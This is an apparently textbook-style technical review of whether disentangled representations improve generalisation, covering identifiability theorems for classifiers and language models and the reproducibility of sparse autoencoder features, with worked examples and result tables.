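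## Experiments on whether recovered factors improve generalisation

To test whether separated factors help a model with new data, researchers train it on part of a data set with known factors and test it on the rest. If the training pictures show squares only on the left but hearts everywhere, a square on the right is a new combination of familiar values. If nothing appears on the right in training, that position is a new value. Separating the factors might help with a new combination, because the model could reuse what it has learned about each factor. It is less likely to help with a new value, because the training data contain no example of it.

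In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) compared three levels of difficulty. Their first data set, dSprites, contains squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

| Test | Pictures withheld from training |
|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | One of 243 combinations of all five factors: small ellipses at the bottom right, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees |
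| Recombination-to-range | All squares in the right half, about a sixth of the data |
| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half |

### Failures on new combinations

Montero and colleagues trained several kinds of VAE to reconstruct pictures. All could reconstruct the withheld ellipses, but none passed the other two tests. More disentangled models did no better. In the failed tests, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled models drew a clear shape that had appeared there in training. The results were similar on 3D Shapes, a data set of coloured objects in a room, when the researchers withheld oblong objects in half of the colours.

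None of these VAEs separated the factors perfectly, so better codes might have helped. To test this, the researchers trained a decoder on the true factor values, but it still could not generate images of the withheld combinations. Recovering the factors was therefore not enough for this decoder to generalise.

They also tried a task that requires separate control of each factor. The model received two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and had to give the first picture the shape of the second. Training on this task produced well-separated codes, but the error (negative log-likelihood) still rose from 50 on training pictures to 346 in the recombination-to-range test, and from 32 to 19,139 in the extrapolation test.

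In another 2021 study, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches. According to a summary in *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), the models had moderate success on some artificial data sets, including 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic images and harder tests. Schott and colleagues did not find the expected benefit from disentanglement either.

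### Errors in the encoder

In their 2022 study, Montero and colleagues checked whether the encoder was at fault by examining the codes of models that had separated the factors almost perfectly on the training pictures. For combinations of shape with position or colour that had been withheld from training, the encoders often put the codes in the wrong place, close to those of combinations in the training data. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factors made similar errors.

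The models did succeed on some new combinations. When Montero and colleagues withheld 3D Shapes rooms with a warm floor colour and a cold wall colour from training, the models still encoded and reconstructed them correctly. They explain that floor and wall colour affect different pixels, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels.

A similar distinction applies to the theorems on additive decoders, which cover new combinations of separate parts of a scene, such as the floor and the wall. A square on the right is a new combination of one object's factors, so the theorems would not guarantee success even for an additive decoder, and the failures on dSprites do not contradict them.

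The floor and wall test was also easier because it withheld only about a sixteenth of the pictures, while the shape and colour test withheld about an eighth. But the amount withheld cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, models that had never seen a circle in the middle of the picture still encoded one correctly. When the researchers added a second shape and withheld only squares from the middle, the models failed, even though the withheld share had fallen from about 9% to 4.5%.

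The success with circles is also an exception to the pixel-based explanation, since horizontal and vertical position together determine where the circle appears. The model may have interpolated between circles on all sides of the gap.

### Correlated factors

In real data, some combinations are rare rather than absent. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models to study this case. They used five versions of standard data sets, each with one pair of correlated factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

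exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²).

At the strongest correlation, σ = 0.2, the combination (0, 1) was about 270,000 times less likely than (0, 0).

Träuble and colleagues proved that a VAE with independent factors in its prior cannot perfectly fit data with correlated factors without mixing the true factors. Their example is body height and foot length. If each has its own independent code, the model generates too many tall people with small feet. If both are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, separate codes reduce the average log-likelihood by 0.83. Suitably scaled codes for their sum and difference are independent and fit perfectly, but each mixes height with foot length.

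The experiments agreed with this result. Even the most disentangled of 180 models trained on strongly correlated 3D Shapes data mixed object size and viewing angle in two of its codes. Examples of the models' output suggest that they could still generalise to combinations of factors outside the training distribution, so separate codes were apparently not necessary for this. Träuble and colleagues separated the factors by using a few labels after training, or by training on pairs of pictures that shared some factors.

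*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that training codes to be independent fails when the factors are correlated, even with full labels. If height and foot length are correlated, for example, independent codes must lose information about at least one of them. The paper instead trains codes to be independent among examples with the same value of a factor, so the codes for height and foot length should be independent among people with the same foot length. The resulting representations were robust to changes in the correlation between factors.

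### Predictors that use the codes

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, found that disentanglement was a good predictor of accuracy under distribution shift across 1,080 β-VAEs. They trained the β-VAEs on simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube, with seven partly correlated factors. They then trained a separate model to recover the factors from the codes, for example using only pictures with red cubes, and tested it on other colours.

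The toy car shows how separate codes can help. Suppose a predictor learns to estimate position z₁ from pictures that all have the colour z₂ = 0. If position has its own code, a new colour does not affect the estimate. With the rotated codes w₁ = 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ and w₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, a decision tree might use only w₁ and estimate position as w₁/0.8, which is too low by 0.75 when the colour changes to 1. A linear regression that uses the smallest possible weights would compute 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂, which equals z₁ for every colour. The benefit of separate codes therefore depends on the predictor. Dittadi and colleagues report results for boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

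Several differences between the studies help explain why their conclusions disagree:

- **The task.** Montero and colleagues asked models to draw an unfamiliar combination. Dittadi and colleagues asked predictors to estimate the other factors when the colour was new, and did not test prediction of the colour itself.
- **The encoder's training data.** In some of the robot tests, the encoder had already seen every colour, and only the predictor faced new data. In other tests, the colours were also new to the encoder, or the pictures were real photographs. The encoders in the dSprites tests had never seen the withheld combinations.
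- **Identifiability.** Most of the VAEs in the 2021 study by Montero and colleagues learned from unlabelled pictures, which do not identify the factors. Half of the robot models learned from pairs of pictures that differed in one factor, and only these models reached high disentanglement. But identifiability cannot explain all of the disagreement, since the decoder trained on the true factors also failed.

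The robot study does not establish that disentanglement caused the better predictions. Among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also had better reconstructions and higher likelihood bounds. Some models may have trained more successfully, which could have improved both their disentanglement and their predictions.

### Tests of the compositional theorems

The theorems on compositional generalisation require a decoder with a suitable structure, and experiments can test whether adding this structure helps. In a study of known composition rules, Wiedemer and colleagues trained two kinds of network to draw two sprites from the true factor values. The ordinary network drew the whole picture at once, while the compositional network, with about the same total number of parameters, drew each sprite separately and then combined them. In the harder training set, at least one sprite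 was always in a standard setting while the other varied.

| Training pictures | Network | R² on similar pictures | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| All combinations | Compositional | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One sprite in a standard setting | Ordinary | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| One sprite in a standard setting | Compositional | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| As above, with some sprite positions missing | Compositional | 0.95 | 0.90 |

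A negative R² means that the network did worse than one that always draws the average picture. The ordinary network could draw all combinations after training on them, so its failure was not due to a lack of capacity. When some positions never appeared in training, the compositional network failed exactly at those positions, as expected from the theory. It also did poorly, with an R² of 0.59, when the two sprites were so similar throughout training that one always hid part of the other.

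Another version of the network generalised well even though its rule for combining the sprites violated one of the theorem's conditions. The conditions, though sufficient, are therefore not always necessary.

In the object-centric study, the model also had to find the factors. Wiedemer and colleagues trained Slot Attention on pictures of two objects that never overlapped, with only a diagonal band of combinations in the training data. They then added the features required by their theorem one after another.

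| Version of Slot Attention | R² for factors, new combinations | R² for pictures, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With compositional consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed instead of random starting values as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made little difference to the whole model's scores. Maps of the decoder's errors show that it drew new combinations better, but the encoder still assigned them the wrong codes. The consistency loss trains the encoder on recombined pictures, so it addresses the kind of error that Montero and colleagues found in 2022. The researchers added this loss only to models that already had an additive decoder, so the experiment does not show how much it would help without one.

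*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) also concerns how a network uses separated factors, and considers forcing it to render them.

Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to biology in *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction*, which models how cells change over time after a genetic or chemical perturbation. They divide the hidden factors into those that respond to perturbations and those that do not. They prove that, with enough different perturbations and some further assumptions, the responsive factors are identifiable up to order, scale and shift, and the others up to an affine map.

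On real gene-editing data, their method predicted the effects of unseen perturbations better than earlier methods. This is encouraging, but it does not show that identifiability caused the improvement, because the methods differ in many other ways. The theorem also assumes that two models agree on how a cell's gene expression depends on its expression at the previous time. The researchers can't observe this dependence directly, because they measure different cells at each time.

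### A test on cell microscopy

Nelson and colleagues tested whether their method, linear ICA applied to an autoencoder's codes, also helps with real data. Biologists can switch off a gene and photograph stained cells to see whether the cells change. But the pictures also differ for technical reasons, such as the microscope used or the day of the experiment. These differences, called batch effects, can cause a classifier to make mistakes on pictures from a new batch.

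The researchers started with OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder that had already learned from pictures of this kind by filling in hidden patches. They took the code of one patch from each picture, about 222,000 in all, and prepared four versions:

1. the original codes;
2. whitened codes, which principal component analysis makes uncorrelated and rescales to equal variance;
3. whitened codes that ICA then rotates;
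4. whitened codes with a random rotation.

For each version, Nelson and colleagues trained boosted decision trees to tell cells with a perturbed gene from unperturbed controls. Each plate of cells served as a batch. According to the main text, they trained on 80% of the plates, tested on the remaining 20% and repeated this with different splits. The appendix instead describes training a classifier on each plate and testing it on all the others. Both designs test classifiers on new plates, but the second trains each classifier on much less varied data.

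The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen perturbed picture higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance. The number after each gene is the number of experiments, each using a different guide molecule to target the gene.

| Gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, ICA | Whitened, random rotation |
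|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 (1) | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H (1) | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK (1) | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR (6) | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 (6) | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC (1) | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA had the highest score for every gene. For MTOR, whitening raised the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.690 and ICA raised it to 0.705, while a random rotation after whitening gave 0.679 (all standard errors were 0.003). All the experiments shared the same 22,062 control pictures, so the results for the six genes are not independent confirmations.

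The random rotation is the most informative control. All three whitened versions contain the same information because they differ only by rotations, which can be undone. ICA's advantage over the random rotation, between 0.023 and 0.043, must therefore come from its choice of coordinates. That choice affects decision trees because they split on one coordinate at a time. A linear classifier with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights would give the same predictions for all three versions, so the study does not show that ICA would help every kind of classifier.

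Whitening alone also usually did better than whitening followed by a random rotation, possibly because some principal components are already close to useful factors. ICA's advantage over whitening alone was between 0.004 and 0.025, smaller than its advantage over the random rotation.

The gain was smallest for PLK1, where ICA raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.815, each with a standard error of 0.002. Classifiers using the original codes already detected this perturbation much better than the others, so batch effects may have interfered less. ICA led the trees to concentrate on fewer coordinates for the other genes, but not for PLK1. Nelson and colleagues measured this concentration on a scale where 0 means that the trees use all coordinates equally. It went from 0.307 to 0.305 for PLK1 and from 0.201 to 0.233 for MTOR.

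To test whether ICA separates biological from technical variation, the researchers compared predictions from the most useful quarter of the coordinates with predictions from the rest. The top quarter's AUROC was higher by 16% with the original codes, 29% after the random rotation, 33% after whitening and 39% after ICA. Information about perturbations was therefore most concentrated after ICA, but this does not show what the other coordinates contain. A more direct test would be to predict the plate from each group of coordinates.

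The published scores cover only new plates, so we cannot tell whether ICA narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new plates or improved classification equally on both. The researchers also appear to have fitted whitening and ICA to images from all plates, including the test plates. They used no labels for this step, but ICA may still have adapted its coordinates to the test plates, so the gain might be smaller on a plate left out of the fitting.

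### Evidence about cause

To measure the effect of separating the factors, an experiment has to change how information is arranged in the codes without changing the information. The random rotation does this for the microscopy data, so it supports a causal claim about how the choice of coordinates affects generalisation. It doesn't establish that ICA's coordinates are the true biological factors, because no one knows what those factors are.

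The Slot Attention experiment has known factors and varies the decoder and the training procedure. All four versions recovered the factors equally well on familiar combinations, with an R² of 0.99, but their scores for drawing new combinations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. How well the models recovered the factors in training therefore doesn't explain the differences in generalisation. A high recovery score on the training distribution is not enough to predict success on new combinations.

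A stronger test would combine the two designs. Researchers could take a representation with known, well-separated factors, mix the factors by rotations of increasing size, and train the same predictors on each version. If accuracy on factor combinations withheld from training fell steadily as the mixing increased, while accuracy on combinations seen in training stayed the same, this would be direct evidence that separating the factors improves generalisation for those predictors.

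## Comparisons of separately trained networks

Engineers build most neural networks without any identifiability theorem in mind. They train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and image classifiers to predict a label. If two such networks start from different random weights and learn to make exactly the same predictions, their last layers must agree up to a linear map. The guarantees are weaker for earlier layers and for networks whose predictions match only approximately.

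### Identical predictions

Language models and classifiers usually compute probabilities from two sets of vectors. The last layer turns the input x into an embedding f(x), and the network stores an unembedding g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum covers all outputs y′.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form always give the same probabilities, then f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. If the embeddings have M coordinates, the theorem requires M + 1 outputs whose unembeddings differ in M linearly independent directions. This is the diversity condition. The proof has three steps:

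1. The log odds of output y against a reference output y₀ are f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), because the sum in the denominator cancels.
2. Both models have the same log odds, so f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
3. Write this equation for M outputs, and let the differences between unembeddings be the columns of matrices L and L′. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and inverting L′ᵀ gives A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

For example, two classifiers distinguish cats, dogs and foxes using embeddings with two coordinates.

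| | g(cat) | g(dog) | g(fox) | Embedding of one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Model 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) |

In both models, the log odds of dog against cat are 2 and those of fox against cat are 1, so both give probabilities of 9% for cat, 67% for dog and 24% for fox. If the first model's embedding of a picture is (f₁, f₂), the second model's is (f₁ − ½f₂, ½f₂). A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on an embedding, can therefore make the same distinctions with either model. But the first coordinate compares dogs with cats in Model 1 and mixes two comparisons in Model 2, so a label for that coordinate in Model 1 would not describe it in Model 2.

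If we remove the foxes, only f₁ affects Model 1's predictions, and f₂ can be any function of the picture. The diversity condition excludes this case. A classifier with ten classes and 512 embedding coordinates has too few classes to meet the condition. The 2019 language model GPT-2 can easily meet it because it has about 50,000 tokens and its smallest version has 768 coordinates.

### Linear patterns in equivalent models

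Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the diversity condition in *All or None* and allowed the two models' embeddings to differ in size. They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their embeddings that affect the predictions, with a matching map for the unembeddings. The other parts can differ in any way, like f₂ when there are no foxes. The same number of dimensions affects the predictions in both models.

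This result helps to explain why researchers find similar linear patterns in different language models. One such pattern concerns questions about a text s. Let s + q be the text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?". In some models, the embedding of s + q is approximately an affine function of the embedding of s:

f(s + q) = Bf(s) + b.

When f(s + q) ≈ Bf(s) + b, a linear probe on f(s) can predict the model's answer before anyone asks the question q. If this relation is exact in one model and a second model has f′ = Af, then f′(s + q) = ABA⁻¹f′(s) + Ab, so the second model also has a relation of this form. Marconato and colleagues proved that if such a property involves only the parts of the embeddings that affect predictions, either all equivalent models have it or none do.

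Another pattern is that the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". In terms of predictions, this means that

log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)],

with the same β for every text s. Equivalent models must share this relation, but the vectors themselves need to be parallel only in the dimensions that affect predictions.

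Researchers often see parallel lines when they simply plot the directions in which the vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions in the irrelevant dimensions would hide these lines. Either real models satisfy the diversity condition, or something else in their training keeps the distortions small. The theorem also doesn't explain why any model has linear patterns.

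### Nearly identical predictions

In practice, separately trained networks never produce exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero even when their embeddings are very different.

A simple version of their construction has four classes and two-dimensional embeddings. Every picture's embedding has length 1 and points in one of four directions. The unembedding of the picture's class points in the same direction and has length ρ.

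| | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | cat | dog | fox | owl |
| Model 2 | cat | fox | dog | owl |

With ρ = 10, both models give the correct class a probability of 99.99%, and the divergence between them is 0.00045. With ρ = 20, the divergence falls to 0.00000004. Each model's embeddings are the same for both values of ρ. No linear map can turn Model 1's embeddings into Model 2's, because a linear map keeps opposite points opposite, and cats and foxes are opposite each other in Model 1 but at right angles in Model 2.

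The models' predictions differ only for very unlikely answers. For a picture of a cat, the log odds of dog against fox are 10 in Model 1 and −10 in Model 2. The divergence gives this difference little weight because both answers have probabilities below 0.01%, whereas the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses all log odds equally.

The same construction gives two classifiers that have almost no training loss but unrelated embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues found that classifiers with similar performance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had substantially different embeddings. They also defined a stricter distance between models, based on log probabilities. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε. In experiments with synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar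 representations.

Language models are often uncertain about the next token, so the construction describes them less well than it describes accurate classifiers. Even so, most of the 50,000 tokens are very unlikely in any given context, and the training loss does little to determine the log odds between them. Marconato and colleagues also mention the problem that these models give every sequence a positive probability, though some sequences never occur in real text, so the models can approach the true distribution but never match it.

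### Intermediate layers

Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to layers before the last. Their Theorem 1 divides a network into an encoder f, which computes the intermediate layer, and a map g from that layer to the output. It makes three main assumptions:

- All perfectly trained networks compute the same outputs.
- The map g is smooth and one-to-one, and it changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction.
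- The intermediate codes fill a convex region.

Under the conditions of Theorem 1, the codes from two training runs agree up to a rigid map, which is a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. The proof and the bound on the remaining error are the same as for the theorem on autoencoders, except that a second trained network replaces the true mixing function. Theorem 1 therefore requires no assumption about how the data were generated.

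It doesn't require perfect reconstruction either. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, but the visible parts usually don't determine exactly what was hidden. Its best output under squared error is still unique, because it is the average of all the possibilities.

For classifiers, the assumption that g is one-to-one is implausible, since later layers may discard information that doesn't help predict the label. The bound is also as loose as the one in the theorem on autoencoders.

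The application to language models also seems to have a gap. Nelson and colleagues take the last layer as the output, but the theorem of Roeder and colleagues determines that layer only up to a linear map, which may stretch distances. If the intermediate layer is the last layer itself, g is the identity and L = 0, so Theorem 1 would imply that last layers always agree up to a rigid map. The two classifiers of cats, dogs and foxes are a counterexample. Using the log odds as the output would avoid this problem, because they are identical in both models, but then the map from the intermediate layer to the log odds would have to nearly preserve distances.

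Theorem 2 shows that if two sets of codes already agree up to a linear map and a small error, whitening and linear ICA again leave only the order and signs of the components undetermined, apart from a limited error. If one set of whitened codes is a rotated copy of the other, the directions that ICA finds rotate with it. The codes do not have to consist of independent factors, as long as ICA has a clearly defined optimum.

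### How closely real networks agree

In an early study, Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, and found that the representations became more linearly related with more training, more data and wider layers. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The best linear maps between the models gave much stronger correlations for the last layers than for the three earlier layers examined. The later theorem of Marconato and colleagues covers this comparison because the four models differ in width.

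Nelson and colleagues compared newer models, including two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They mapped one network's codes onto the other's in four ways, then divided the average distance that remained by the largest distance between any two codes.

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid map with scaling | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
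| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The rigid and linear maps use information about which codes belong to the same input. ICA finds its coordinates in each network separately, and the researchers then match these coordinates across networks by order and sign.

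Nelson and colleagues describe the linear agreement between the Pythia models as excellent, but this is hard to judge. An error of 0.131 means that the distance between a code and its counterpart averages 13% of the largest distance. The table has no baseline, such as the error from predicting the mean code for every input. The measurements are also in-sample, and a linear map between codes with 768 coordinates has about 590,000 parameters, so the error on new text could be higher. The masked autoencoders agree much more closely after a linear map, even though the exact linear theorem applies to models like Pythia and not to masked autoencoders.

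ICA achieved 25% of the rigid map's improvement for Pythia and between 38% and 59% for the other pairs, so individual ICA coordinates still differ considerably between the two Pythia runs. The Pythia and ResNet comparisons use the layer just before the output, so they do not test what Theorem 1 implies about earlier layers.

### From agreement to the true factors

Two networks can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If every dog in the training pictures stands on grass and every cat is indoors, two classifiers might both learn to represent grass, agree on every training picture, and mistake a cat on a lawn for a dog. Roeder and colleagues warn that identifiable models may learn the same biases from a data set each time they are trained on it.

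To prove that a network recovers the factors behind the data, we need assumptions about those factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, make such assumptions for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss. The factors z lie on a sphere, and those of class a cluster around a typical direction vₐ, with density proportional to exp(κ vₐ·z). If all classes are equally common, the true log odds of class a against class b are

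κ(vₐ − v_b)·z.

A perfect classifier must have the same log odds as the true process, so the argument for two models with identical predictions applies with the true process in place of one model. With enough varied classes, the embedding is a linear function of the true factors. If the embeddings also have length 1, this function can only be a rotation or reflection.

The crucial assumption is that the log odds are linear in the factors. This is often implausible for language if we treat tokens as classes. The word "bank" follows some texts about money and some about rivers, so the factors of these texts probably form two clusters. The theorem also doesn't cover factors that have the same distribution in every class. For real images, Nelson and colleagues note that a linear map could read off concepts from such a network's representation, but they find no clear demonstration that the network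 separated the factors.

### Next-token prediction and human concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, consider language directly. They assume that discrete concepts c, such as topic and sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum covers every combination of concepts. Their theorem states that the embedding is approximately

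f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets hold one number for each combination of concepts. The proof uses Bayes' rule to write log p(y | x) as log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y). It averages this over the concepts that typically go with y, and subtracts the result for a reference token y₀. The diversity condition then allows us to solve for f(x), as in the proof for two models. The last term leaves an error, which further conditions are meant to make small.

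| Assumption | Fit to language |
|---|---|
| The next token depends on the context only through the concepts | Poor, unless the concepts include exact wording: "Janeiro" follows "Rio de" because of those words |
| Concepts are discrete | Reasonable for tense or topic, less so for how positive a review is |
| The unembeddings are diverse | Plausible for models with many more tokens than coordinates |
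| The context and next token almost determine all the concepts | Doubtful for short or ambiguous texts |
| Replacing one of the tokens used in the proof with another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts | Poor for informative tokens |
| The model predicts the next token perfectly | Only approximately true |

The fifth assumption also conflicts with the purpose of the theorem. One part of it requires log p(c | x, yᵢ) and log p(c | x, y₀) to differ by at most δ for every combination of concepts, and the approximation becomes accurate only as δ approaches 0. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals

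log [p(yᵢ | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(yᵢ | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

If it is never larger than δ, the odds of yᵢ against y₀ can change by a factor of at most e^δ from one context to another, or about 11% for δ = 0.1. The log odds of these tokens determine the embedding, so as δ approaches 0, the embedding of a model with fixed unembeddings stops depending on the context. Liu and colleagues intend the condition to cover only the combinations of concepts relevant to a text. This makes the condition weaker, but the problem remains for contexts that share the same relevant combinations.

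Even if the formula were exact, the embedding would not usually determine the probabilities of the concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, more than the 768 coordinates of a small language model's embedding, so different probabilities can give the same embedding. The result is therefore weaker than affine identifiability.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, using 27 counterfactual pairs whose members differ in one concept. They computed the difference between the embeddings in each pair and trained a linear classifier to detect each concept. As predicted, each classifier's weights pointed in roughly the same direction as the embedding difference for its own concept, but not the differences for other concepts.

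We would expect much of this result even if the theorem were false. A classifier trained to separate two sets of embeddings tends to point from one set to the other, and unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. A harder test would use new examples of each concept and include concepts that often occur together, such as formality and politeness.

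## Sparse autoencoders and the reproducibility of features

If two language models make the same predictions, their last layers agree up to a linear map, but that map can mix all the coordinates. Researchers who want to label individual concepts therefore often add a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

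An activation x is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one token. The SAE turns it into a code z and then reconstructs it:

z = σ(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, and σ sets most of the code to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest entries. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². A typical SAE might describe activations of 768 numbers with a dictionary of 4,096 vectors, 40 of them active at a time. Each dictionary vector, with its entry in the code, is a *feature*. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example, as "percentages".

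A feature's label is of little use if the feature disappears when someone retrains the SAE. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that if features change between runs, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch and cannot replicate each other's findings. If the training data are private, outsiders cannot check a label against them, so the label's recurrence in several runs is some of the best evidence available. Methods that edit a feature to steer a model or remove knowledge from it also treat the feature as a well-defined unit.

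### Nearly parallel vectors

SAEs are a fast approximation to *dictionary learning*, an older statistical method. If we already know the dictionary D, the task is to find a code z with at most k nonzero entries that minimises ‖x − Dz‖, where x is the activation. With 4,096 dictionary vectors in 768 dimensions, infinitely many codes reproduce any activation exactly, but there may be only one with at most k nonzero entries.

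Whether the sparse code is unique depends on how distinct the vectors are. A dictionary of unit vectors has the *restricted isometry property* at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Suppose two features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), which are 16 degrees apart. The code (1, −1) has squared length 2, but its reconstruction, (0.04, −0.28), has squared length 0.08. The property therefore holds only for δ of at least 0.96. The activation (0.98, 0.14) lies halfway between the two vectors, and either feature alone reconstructs it with an error of 0.14. An SAE that tolerates this error could use either one. If the vectors were perpendicular, δ would be 0, and activations close to each other would always have similar codes.

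Nobody can check this property for a large dictionary, because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features from 4,096. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore require it only for sets formed by combining the active features of two inputs from the data.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

The first of their two main results is that learning the same dictionary every time does not ensure learning the same codes. A small version of their construction has four features in two dimensions:

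d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8).

The activation (1.4, 1.4) equals both 1.4d₁ + 1.4d₂ and d₃ + d₄. Two SAEs with this dictionary could each reconstruct it perfectly using two features, yet share no active features.

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs learn them. In the general construction, all the dictionary vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which would be a very strange result of training on real activations.

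The second result gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable, up to the order and signs of the features:

- **Low error.** Both SAEs reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε.
- **Distinct features.** In both SAEs, the restricted isometry property holds at some level δ below 1 for the combined active features of any two inputs.
- **Varied combinations.** For every feature, there are two inputs that have only that feature in common. For any two features, there are also two inputs that each contain one of them and share no features.
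- **Varied strengths.** When a set of features occurs together, their coefficients vary independently enough to fill a region of k dimensions.

To see how the proof works, suppose each text activates two features. Texts about sport in France have activations in the plane spanned by "sport" and "France", and texts about sport in Japan have activations in the plane spanned by "sport" and "Japan". If the coefficients vary, the activations spread out over each plane, and a second SAE can have a low error only if pairs of its features span nearly the same two planes. The planes meet in a single line, the direction of "sport", so the second SAE must have a feature close to that line. If sport and France always occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions within it.

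The errors in the dictionary and the codes both shrink to zero as ε does. Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak, and they replaced it with the one above.

For k = 40 and activations of length 1, the formal theorem requires the error ε to be below 0.007, even if the features are perfectly perpendicular. The paper's best SAE trained on a language model had a mean squared error of 0.148, or a typical error of nearly 0.4. The theorem therefore does not cover these models, although it suggests which properties should help.

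### From synthetic data to a language model

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first, AbsTopK, allows negative coefficients, so the dictionary doesn't need separate vectors for opposite directions. The second adds a penalty that favours the restricted isometry property. The third replaces the single encoding step with five steps that progressively improve the code.

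The table compares separately trained SAEs. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched vectors. Code overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs for an input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Version | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: code overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: dictionary similarity | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
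|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

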